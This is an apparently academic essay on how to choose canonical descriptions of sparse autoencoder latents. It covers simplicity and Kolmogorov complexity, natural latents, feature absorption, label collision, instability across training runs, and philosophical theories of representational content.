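It takes a separate argument to show that shorter labels are also more likely to be right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this question in their explanatory virtues framework, a list of properties that make one explanation better than another. They use "virtue" only for properties that indicate truth, and "value" for any property researchers prize. The list combines four traditions in the philosophy of science and includes accuracy, internal consistency, falsifiability, the unification of many observations and the use of general laws.

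They consider three virtues most important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation predicts data that nobody used to construct it. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity. If $k$ is in bits and the logarithm has base 2, this is the two-part code with its sign reversed, because an efficient code spends $-\log_2 P(\text{data}\mid E)$ bits on the data. So two of the three main virtues depend on how we measure complexity. Fruitfulness doesn't, and it would favour "pets" if a hamster made the unit fire, but it can't separate descriptions that agree on every input.

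The framework contains three measures of simplicity. Parsimony counts the entities in an explanation, conciseness is its length in bits given some background theory, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different measures can rank explanations differently, and that it is often unclear what counts as an entity. For example, "dogs or cats" seems to involve two kinds of thing and "pets" only one, but a pet needs an owner, so "pets" may involve two as well. They call the right measure of simplicity for interpretability an open question.

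In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a reason to expect simple explanations of networks to be true. They argue that a network that performs well on new data has learned regularities in its training data, and that regularities make data compressible. They call the ideal account of the resulting internal computation the network's ur-explanation, and judge other explanations by how closely they match it.

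This argument supports looking for short explanations of networks that generalise. It is weaker for a single feature because, as they accept, some networks memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. A neat description of a feature in such a network would probably be wrong. They also note that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Their test of a match compares an explanation's predicted activations with the model's own, so two descriptions that predict the same activations would match equally well.

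Méloux and colleagues still found several explanations of their small networks after taking simplicity into account. They doubt that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, would be enough to choose between competing explanations, and ask whether we should really dismiss an entirely different explanation because it uses one more node. They compare the problem to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations make identical predictions but posit different underlying entities.

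### Length depends on vocabulary

The main objection to choosing the shortest description is that length depends on the language. In English, "pets" (4 characters) is shorter than "dogs or cats" (12), but in French, "animaux de compagnie" (20) is longer than "chiens ou chats" (15). A rule that picks the shortest label would choose "pets" for an English annotator and "chiens ou chats" for a French one, though the network is the same. The same problem arises with "grue" and "green".

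Kolmogorov complexity may seem to measure simplicity in a way that doesn't depend on language. The Kolmogorov complexity $K_U(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal computer $U$ print $x$. A universal computer can run any program, given a suitable translation. For a feature, the string could be the list of ones and zeros that records which inputs make it fire. Two descriptions with the same extension correspond to the same string, so its complexity can't rank them, but the shortest program for the string might still serve as the canonical description.

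According to the invariance theorem, for any two universal computers $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)| \le c.$$

The proof is to write a program for $U$ that imitates $V$ and put it in front of any program written for $V$. The combination runs on $U$ and is longer than the original program by a fixed amount, whatever $x$ is. The same works in the other direction, and $c$ is the larger of the two amounts. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, and notes that the constant may be large but becomes irrelevant for long enough strings.

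Labels are short enough that changing the computer can change which one is simplest. Suppose two descriptions are the shortest programs for their extensions on $U$, at 20 and 45 bits. If $c$ is 200, the theorem allows their lengths on $V$ to be 60 and 40 bits, which reverses the order. It guarantees the same order only if the gap is greater than $2c$, or 400 bits. These numbers are fairly realistic. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts that Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the theorem's discoverers, supposed that reasonable choices of computer would agree to within hundreds of bits. A difference of that size is negligible for a novel but too large for ranking labels.

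One can easily construct a language that reverses which of two descriptions is simpler. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains that one can add a very short command to an existing language that prints some chosen string. One could also design a universal computer on which a row of zeros is more complex than any other string of the same length. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls this dependence on the choice of machine a fundamental problem for short sequences.

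The choice of programming language matters most if we treat description length as evidence. A common way to do that is to give a description of $L$ bits a prior probability proportional to $2^{-L}$. A gap of 25 bits then favours the shorter description by about 33 million to one before anyone looks at the data. If the gap results from the choice of language, it would be strange to be that confident about the network.

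The objection is weaker when we describe many features at once. Someone who wants a special word for "dogs or cats" can define it once and use it in every label. The few hundred bits needed to translate between vocabularies are negligible across a million labels. So description length might identify a good vocabulary for a whole dictionary of features, and penalise words that shorten only one label. But it might not settle the choice between two labels for one feature, because changing a single label hardly affects the total length.

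### Whose vocabulary?

Fixing a vocabulary would avoid the objection, if there is a good reason to prefer that vocabulary. Ordinary human language is the obvious candidate, because people have to read the labels. It may also suit language models, because a model trained on human text may well develop features for things that people have words for. But the French example shows that "human language" isn't one vocabulary. Human words also fit some features badly. For example, the token "coff" seems to trigger the coffee latent but has no everyday name. If annotators always looked for the shortest ordinary phrase, they would tend to find familiar concepts whether or not the network used them.

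David Lewis's natural properties offer a vocabulary that doesn't depend on any speaker. Lewis held that a few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and that others are more natural the more simply one can define them from these. If he was right, there is a privileged language for measuring the length of definitions, and the definition of "grue" is objectively longer than that of "green". But nobody can write out the definition of "dog" in terms of mass and charge, let alone compare its length with that of "pet". It is only a guess, but "dogs or cats" might be preferable to "pets" on this theory, despite the "or", because dogs and cats are at least biological kinds.

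Whether a property is natural also doesn't depend on the network. Suppose one network recognises pets by their species, another recognises them by collars, leads and sofas, and both respond to the same pictures. A ranking by naturalness would give both the same description, although they do different things. Lewis's theory would need an additional argument that networks tend to represent natural properties, but a network trained to sort photographs for a pet shop could well learn an unnatural one.

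The third option is to measure length in the model's own features. If the pet unit adds up an earlier latent for dogs and another for cats, "dogs or cats" is a short description. If it instead adds up latents for collars, leads and sofas, a description based on domestic life is shorter. A major advantage of this option is that simplicity becomes a fact about the network. It also fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi's idea of an ur-explanation, which they express as computations over the network's learned representations.

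Preferring the simplest description works only if we restrict the terms a description can use. In a dictionary of 34 million latents, an index number takes about 25 bits, and a latent's own index number perfectly describes when it fires, so every latent would have a short, accurate and uninformative description. We could allow descriptions to refer only to latents from earlier layers, but the same question would arise about what each of those represents. The chain of descriptions ends at the input, which for a language model consists of tokens from a fixed list. But descriptions written entirely in tokens would be very long, and the shortest might not resemble anything a person would call content.

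The vocabulary also depends on which dictionary the researcher trained. Description length could help choose among dictionaries, but only for a given body of text and tolerance for error. I think this vocabulary is still the most promising of the three for a question about a network, but it currently leaves the researcher too many choices to produce a single canonical label.

### Concepts that survive translation

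Instead of choosing a vocabulary, we could look for concepts that any suitable vocabulary must be able to express. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies when such concepts exist. A latent here is an unobserved variable in a probabilistic model of the world, such as the temperature of a gas, not a unit of a sparse autoencoder.

They consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to know that her variable $\Lambda$ is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his could work out the value of hers. This has to hold whatever variable Bob uses, as long as it fully explains the connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has this guarantee exactly when her variable meets two conditions:

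- **Mediation:** $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once the value of $\Lambda$ is known.
- **Redundancy:** either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the detailed states of two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. Either region determines the temperature almost exactly, and once the temperature is known, the details of one region give almost no further information about the other.

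The conditions are sufficient because Bob's variable accounts for the whole connection between the two observables, so it must contain everything they have in common. By redundancy, that includes the value of Alice's variable, so Bob's variable determines it. The conditions are also necessary. Mediation is part of the set-up, because Alice's variable has to account for the connection too. Redundancy is needed because Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his variable, so Alice's has to be a function of each one alone.

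The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always reveals the recorded side, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the recorded side.

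A natural latent is simple in a sense that doesn't depend on words. It is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the observables, since every other variable that does so contains at least as much information. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents for the same observables, each latent determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will often converge on such variables, though their theorems don't prove this. As evidence that different minds share concepts, they note that babies learn new words from a few examples and that researchers find human-interpretable structure in neural networks.

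The guarantee requires the observers to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$. A human and a network may not agree on either. Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined from each observable alone and the observables are independent given that quantity.

The pet unit shows how demanding these conditions are. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two photographs of the same animal. Either photograph shows whether the animal is a dog or a cat, so the dog-or-cat variable meets the redundancy condition. It fails mediation, because both photographs also show the same coat and markings. Whether the animal is a pet fails mediation for the same reason, and it may also fail redundancy, since a feral cat can look just like a pet one. A variable that met both conditions would have to describe the individual animal in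 some detail, which neither "pets" nor "dogs or cats" does.

Natural latents also leave the choice of wording open. Under the theorem, two variables are interchangeable if each determines the other, so relabelling a variable's values gives an equivalent variable. At the animal shelter, where the only pets are dogs and cats, Alice could call her variable "pet" and Bob could call his "dog or cat", and they could translate perfectly between the two without agreeing on a label.

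## How general should a description be?

"Pets" is a more general description than "dogs or cats", since it also covers hamsters. A general description covers many cases with one rule, which many philosophers of science count as a virtue, and it predicts how a feature will respond to untested cases. But a large dictionary may contain dozens of latents that respond to pets, and the label "pets" wouldn't distinguish them. Scoring formulas can detect when a label is too broad or too narrow for the recorded activations. They are less helpful when a latent follows a general rule with a few odd exceptions, or when many latents follow almost the same rule.

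### A rule with exceptions

Larger dictionaries tend to have more specific latents. A small dictionary may have a single latent for mathematics, while a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an example in Gemma-2-2B, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". This split is fairly harmless because each latent has a clear description, and "starts with L" describes the pair.

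Feature absorption makes it harder to decide how general a description should be. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general latent may fire on "lemon" and "ladder" but not on "lion", because the "lion" latent already encodes the first letter.

Chanin and colleagues traced a case like this for the letter S. Latent 6510 in one dictionary fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", although the model can name that word's first letter. Latent 1085 fires on "short" and its variants. To locate the information about the first letter, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on one direction in the model's activations. Latent 1085's direction had a small component along the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly,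 so it contributed a similar amount. Switching off latent 1085 sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the latent's S component.

Absorption happens because the training objective rewards it. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{t}$ the direction for everything else the model records about "short". Assume that both have length 1 and are at right angles, so the activations on "short" are $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}$. A dictionary can reconstruct this perfectly with two latents, one for each direction, or with a single latent whose direction is $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}$. The standard activity penalty is lower for the single latent:

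$$\|\mathbf{s}\|+\|\mathbf{t}\| = 2, \qquad \|\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}\| = \sqrt{2}\approx 1.41.$$

Nothing changes for other words that start with S, so the dictionary does better overall if the general latent stays silent on "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, a dictionary with four latents recovered all of them. They then let one direction occur only alongside another, as "short" occurs only alongside "starts with S". The general latent stopped firing whenever the specific direction was present, but the direction it added to the reconstruction was still exactly the general one.

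Latent 6510 has two candidate descriptions. "Starts with S, except 'short'" better predicts when it fires, though there may be further exceptions, while "starts with S" better describes what it contributes when it does. The latent's activations alone wouldn't justify calling its failure to fire on "short" a mistake, just as they didn't for the latent that missed Cyrillic Serbian. But the probe detects the letter in the model's activations on "short", and the model's answer depends on that component, so the gap seems to be in the dictionary rather than the model. "Starts with S" is therefore the better account of what the model represents. Anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector, for example of deceptive behaviour, also needs to know the exceptions.

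This reasoning has a weakness, because the researchers chose the clean rule from the start by training the probe on words sorted by first letter. They might not have thought to look for a less familiar rule, and then they would have had no basis for calling it a failure when the feature did not activate.

Listing the exceptions could also make a description very long. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the general latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates. But the exceptions may follow a pattern, and a short description such as "starts with S, unless a more specific latent covers the word" might predict most of them. That description refers to other latents, so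 it would have to change if the researcher trained a different dictionary.

Latent 1085 could be labeled "the word 'short'" or "the word 'short', which starts with S". Both labels apply to exactly the same tokens, so no test input could separate them. The experiment with the S component gives a reason to prefer the longer label, at least as a description of what the latent contributes. In a dictionary without absorption, the latent for "short" would fire on the same tokens, and the shorter label would be enough.

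### One label on 101 latents

In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, Jordan McCann, the sole author, argues for more specific labels. The 722 human-labelled latents, from Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, had only 235 distinct labels between them. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 latents, in 18 different places in the two models. About 82 per cent of the latents shared their label with at least one other. (The counts that McCann gives for the two models add up to 747, and the one duplicate entry mentioned doesn't explain the difference, so some of these figures may be slightly off.)

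McCann measures how far a label narrows down which latent it belongs to. Picking out one of $N$ equally likely latents takes $\log_2 N$ bits. If $n_a$ latents share the label $a$, then someone who knows the label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits to find the right one. Averaging over all the latents, the information that a label provides is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a.$$

With four latents, three labelled "plural nouns" and one labelled "she", this is $2-\tfrac34\log_2 3\approx 0.81$ bits out of 2. For the 722 latents, it is 6.65 bits out of 9.50. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven latents, and the label "plural nouns" alone accounts for roughly a third of those bits.

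We can't tell from these numbers how often labels would repeat across a whole dictionary. Many of the labels concern grammatical number, such as "plural subjects" and "promotes singular verbs", and the annotators had looked at many latents from the same area. McCann expects labels written by language models to repeat even more often, but didn't test this.

The usual scores don't penalise repeated labels, since they check a description against one latent at a time. McCann's main proposal is to compare each latent with its neighbours. For a latent $f$, take the $k$ other latents whose firing overlaps most with its own, and call this set $D(f)$. For each neighbour $g$, sample a text $t^+$ on which $f$ fires and $g$ doesn't, and a text $t^-$ on which $g$ fires and $f$ doesn't. A judge model reads the label of $f$ and estimates the probability $J(t)$ that $f$ fires on each text. The discrimination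 score is how often it ranks the two texts correctly:

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{g\in D(f)}\Pr\big[J(t^+)>J(t^-)\big].$$

A label that fits both latents equally well scores about 0.5, the same as guessing. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the procedure takes about 32 times as much compute as an ordinary score. McCann gives the algorithm but hasn't run it.

An alternative that takes less compute is to divide the ordinary score by the number of latents that share the label, which would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101.

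### Does a correct description have to be unique?

A natural reply to McCann is that two latents could have the same content, just as two copies of a map represent the same territory. If so, the same description would be correct for both. McCann accepts that a model may represent a concept in several layers, and that a repeated label would then be informative about the model. If the purpose of a description is to give a latent's content, it doesn't also have to identify the latent, because the index number already does that.

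The reply is a serious problem for both the measure in bits and the score that is easier to compute. Adding a serial number to every label would raise the information to the full 9.50 bits and remove every penalty for sharing, without making the labels explain anything more. If two latents had the same content, that second score would give a fully correct label only half credit.

Discrimination scoring works better. If two latents fire on exactly the same texts, there is nothing to compare. The score can fall only if the latents behave differently and the label omits the difference. The method is a way of choosing test inputs, since the neighbours supply cases close to the label's boundary. If a neighbour of the pet unit fires on hamsters and the pet unit doesn't, the comparison lowers the score for "pets". But, like the other scores, it can't distinguish between descriptions with the same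 extension.

The reply also doesn't work for most of the 101 latents labelled "plural nouns". The annotators noted that some respond in algebra or in scientific and coding contexts, some respond in several languages, and others predict words such as "are" and "were". These latents are unlikely to all have the same content, so the label was too general for at least some of them.

Two latents that differ only a little are harder to judge. Both may represent plural nouns and differ only in their mistakes, in which case the shared label is right and a score near 0.5 is misleading. Or the small differences may be part of what they represent. A description should include the differences that matter to what the latent represents, but it doesn't need extra detail just to make it unique.

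### Swapping latents between dictionaries

The discussion so far has treated the latents as fixed, but a researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, which determines how specific the latents are. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some size gives the right set. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Their term applies to the set of units, whereas "canonical description" refers to the wording used for one unit.

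To test completeness, the researchers moved latents between dictionaries, a method they call SAE stitching. They trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. If adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the latent supplies missing information. A worse reconstruction means that the smaller dictionary already had that information, which is now included twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. They classified a latent as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. The others were mostly variants of existing latents, and the researchers swapped these in for their counterparts.

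Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 were new compared with the dictionary half its size. One of the new latents fired on the phrase "make sure". When that latent was active, error rose by 0.59 in the smaller dictionary and 0.29 in the larger one. So the smaller dictionary had missed something altogether, rather than describing it more coarsely.

Some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations. Sparsity can favour combinations, as it favoured a separate latent for "both" when two properties could occur together. In Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes, a small dictionary might have six latents, one for each of three colours and three shapes, and a larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

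They looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's latents. It rebuilds each latent's direction as a weighted sum of a few "meta-latent" directions. This meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 latents and used about four for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 latents, a language model read the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and tried to pick the latent's own description from five options. It was right 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.

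The decompositions are suggestive, but they don't show that the content "Einstein" is made up of these parts. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist. The meta-SAE left about 45 per cent of the variance in the directions unexplained, and that could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from Planck. In addition, the wrong options in the test were random latents, which are easy to rule out.

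Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic units, and they recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. Even so, a description can still have the right level of generality for a particular latent. "Blue" is right for a latent in the small dictionary, and "blue square" is right for one in the large dictionary. The two labels don't conflict because they describe different latents.

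### Different starting points

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity. They did this twice, first comparing the vectors that determine when latents fire and then the directions that latents add. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

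Two dictionaries for Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 latents, shared only 42 per cent of them. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 latents, the figure was about 30 per cent. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched latents were hard to describe, but not all. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had nothing to do with citations. Paulo and Belrose take their results to mean that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a list of the features the model truly uses.

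The main reply comes from Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They argue that instability partly reflects how people train the autoencoders, and that researchers should measure it and try to reduce it. Their measure also pairs up the latents of two dictionaries, and then averages the similarity of the pairs:

$$\text{PW-MCC}=\frac{1}{F}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\big|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)})\big|.$$

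Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}'_j$ are the directions in the two dictionaries, and $\pi$ assigns each latent its partner. On Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, the average reached about 0.80 for a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents on each token.

That figure doesn't contradict the 42 per cent, because it is an average similarity, while the 42 per cent is the share of latents that pass a strict test. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half the size, from a different part of the model, with settings chosen because they gave the highest consistency. The studies do disagree about which autoencoders are more stable. Song and colleagues got their best results with TopK designs, whereas Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than the older design with an activity penalty.

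Song and colleagues also had a language model rate the similarity of paired latents' descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs whose directions had a similarity above about 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs with the least similar directions averaged 1.7. So when training finds nearly the same direction twice, the descriptions usually agree. Common latents were much more consistent than rare ones, with average direction similarity ranging from 0.96 for the most frequent group down to 0.51 for the rarest.

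### Which latents come back?

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each from a different random start. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a similar direction. About 52 per cent of the latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, while about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. With longer training, the unstable share fell and levelled off at around 8 per cent.

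Removing a group of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable latents fire less often. Descriptions of the unstable latents were more likely to mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. When the researchers repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random parameters, far fewer latents were stable, so measuring stability can reveal the problem with random networks that the usual scores miss.

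Individually, the unstable latents rarely came back, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they aren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder often finds the right region and then divides it up differently each time. In a plane, for example, any two directions at right angles can specify every point, so different runs can pick different pairs. They tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known directions, 20 of them in a single plane. The other 80 came back almost every time, while those in the plane came back in about a quarter of the runs. This shows that the mechanism can produce instability, but they don't claim that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

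The latents a dictionary learns also depend on how much data it was trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a close match in the reference rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference with far fewer than 50 million tokens, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that two dictionaries have found the same latents. In one moderately similar pair, the label on the small-data latent concerned medical topics, while its partner's concerned mathematical expressions and code.

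### A case for atoms

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer the most direct challenge to the view that there are no canonical units. They assume that a model builds each of its vectors by adding a few directions, called atoms, from a fixed list. They prove that if every combination of atoms occurs in enough variety, no other dictionary can describe the vectors as efficiently. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every vector exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many latents at once.

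They compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". That person would need something like "sidewalktree" plus "nosidewalk" to describe a tree by itself, which is no shorter than having separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

The theory predicts that larger dictionaries should contain the atoms found in smaller ones, plus rarer ones, though it doesn't prove that real models contain atoms. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in all five larger ones. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, compared with a median of 1 per cent for principal component analysis, an older method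 for finding directions.

The theory also predicts that a general latent lost through splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. In one series, the 512-latent dictionary had a latent for the prefix "a" that fired on 96 per cent of inputs beginning with "ab". In the 2,048-latent dictionary, the corresponding latent fired on only 24 per cent of them, and a new "ab" latent covered most of the rest. The general latent recovered in the largest dictionaries, but Peng and colleagues had also let more latents be active at once in those dictionaries, 128 compared with 32 in the small ones. When they allowed 128 in every dictionary, the drop in coverage disappeared, so the recovery may have had little to do with size. They suggest that splitting results mainly from forcing the dictionary to be too sparse.

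This may help explain the conflict with Leask and colleagues, whose dictionaries grew more than a hundredfold while the number of active latents stayed at around 40. With so few active at a time, a single latent for "blue square" is useful. But the two papers also disagree about which latents are basic. Leask and colleagues break latents from a large dictionary into parts that resemble latents from a small one. Peng and colleagues do the reverse. A latent in their 4,096-latent dictionary responds to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise, and they analyse it as a mixture of latents from the largest dictionary. As with the choosing problem, both decompositions are mathematically possible, so we can't tell from a decomposition alone which latents are more fundamental.

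Hierarchies weaken the theory's claim to uniqueness. If every bird is an animal, one can subtract some of the animal direction from the bird direction and raise the animal latent's activation on birds to compensate. The sum is the same, and both latents still fire on the same inputs. Peng and colleagues prove that large dictionaries recover which inputs such latents fire on, but not that they recover the latents' exact directions. So a description of what triggers a latent could be fixed while a description of its direction's effects might vary.

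### Describing units that could have been different

If another training run would have produced different latents, a description of one latent is a weaker claim about the model than it seems. A dictionary may have a latent for country names in court citations, but the claim that the model has a separate unit for them needs further evidence, such as finding the same latent in other runs. A missing latent is just as hard to interpret, because a concept with no latent in one dictionary may have one in another.

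Latents can still have determinate content when different training runs produce different dictionaries, just as two surveyors can divide a country into different districts that each have a definite boundary. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 latents on artificial data with only 80 true directions. The best-matching latents closely matched the true directions, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between whole dictionaries was only 0.77 because each run used its spare latents differently.

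The region that each training run divides differently is a harder case. For example, language models seem to represent the days of the week in a circle. One run might give a latent that fires on Fridays and Saturdays, and another run a latent that fires on Saturdays and Sundays. Both labels could be accurate, and each latent would fire on a definite set of inputs. But if the model only ever uses the circle as a whole, the boundaries between latents come from the random initialization, and "day of the week", as a description of the whole plane, is more informative about the model than either label. The right description may then be too general for any single latent.

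Stability across runs wouldn't determine which description to use either, because researchers match latents by comparing their directions or activations, not their descriptions. A latent for pets could reappear in all 96 runs and still fit "pets" and "dogs or cats" equally well.

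## Do theories of representation give a feature one definite content?

Two descriptions of a feature can both pass tests of what activates it, what effects it has and how stable it is. Theories of content, which explain what it takes for anything to represent something, might still imply that only one description is correct. Philosophers developed most of these theories for animals and people, and the theories often assign different contents to the same state.

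### Dogs, horses and coffins

Suppose an animal's brain goes into a certain state whenever the animal sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use this example to explain the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor raised in 1987. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents dogs or horses in poor light, and an animal that takes a horse for a dog has made no mistake. So a theory of content has to distinguish the causes that belong to a state's content from those that trigger it in error.

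There is also a distance problem, because the dog is only one stage in a chain of causes. It reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image activates the neurons. Each stage correlates with the neural state, so correlation alone doesn't show whether the state represents the dog, the light or the image.

Both problems arise for the latent that fires on "coffee" and on "coffin". Its firing on "coffin" may be an error, or coffins may be part of its content. The causal chain runs from the drink, through a sentence written about it, to the token "coff" and the activity that this token produces in the first layers. The token is an unusually strong candidate for the content because it is the first link to reach the model. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds it tricky to say whether language models represent mainly words or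 also the world, though he thinks they can represent at least the structure of the non-linguistic world.

### Information

Some theories of representation are based on the idea that one thing can carry information about another, as smoke does about fire and a thermometer does about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects these theories with probing. If representing something only required carrying information about it, a successful probe, like the one for words that start with S, would be good evidence of representation.

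Fred Dretske's 1981 theory uses a strict definition. A state $R$ carries the information that a condition $C$ holds only if

$$P(C\mid R)=1.$$

In the earlier example, the latent fires on 90 passages about coffee and 10 about coffins. Given that it fires, the probability that a passage is about coffee is 0.9, and the probability that it contains "coff" is 1. By this definition, the latent carries the information that the passage contains "coff" but never the information that it is about coffee. The definition also makes error impossible, since a state can't carry the information that $C$ when $C$ is false.

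Dretske therefore separated learning from later use. On his account, a state's content is the information it carried while the animal was learning, and the state misrepresents if it later occurs without the condition it indicated then. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, and that a horse in poor light would have triggered the state during learning too, if the animal had seen one. Networks avoid part of this objection, because developers know when training stopped and what was in the data. But any large collection of text mentions coffins, so "coffee" still fails as the feature's content, while "the token 'coff'" and "coffee or coffins" both remain possible. If the only pets in the training pictures were dogs and cats, the pet unit carried the information "pet" and "dog or cat" equally well.

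A weaker definition requires only that $P(C\mid R)$ be greater than $P(C)$. This allows for error, but the latent then carries information about coffee, cafés, breakfast and funerals, so the theory needs another criterion to determine which of these the latent represents.

Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, determines what a state represents by how its causal links depend on one another. Horses in poor light trigger the dog state only because they look like dogs, which already trigger it. If dogs stopped triggering the state, those horses would stop too, but dogs would still trigger it if the horses stopped. Because of this one-way dependence, the state represents dogs. This account allows for error without appealing to a learning period or to what the state is for.

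Asymmetric dependence seems to favour the token as the content of the coffee latent, because coffee and coffins both trigger the latent through "coff". But it is hard to say what would happen if one of these links broke. A researcher could change the network's weights in different ways to make the latent ignore "coffee", and the response to "coffin" might survive some of these changes but not others. To choose the relevant change, we would have to judge which altered network is most similar to the original, and people can disagree about similarity, as the grue example showed.

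Asymmetric dependence also tends to favour causes close to the state, since dogs trigger the state only through images. Fodor replied that no particular image is essential, because dogs produce endlessly many images and the link to dogs would survive the loss of any one. This reply is weaker for the coffee latent if nearly all of its triggers pass through a single token.

### What a frog's detector is for

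Frogs have cells in the eye that respond to small, dark, moving things, and a frog will snap at such a thing with its tongue. In the wild, most of these things are insects that frogs eat, but frogs also snap at lead pellets in the laboratory. The detector might represent flies, small dark moving things, or food. Suppose it fires at everything in this table. The three descriptions then disagree only about which of the firings are mistakes:

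| What moves past the frog | "Fly" | "Small dark moving thing" | "Food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edible fly | correct | correct | correct |
| Poisonous fly | correct | correct | mistake |
| Edible beetle | mistake | correct | correct |
| Lead pellet | mistake | correct | mistake |

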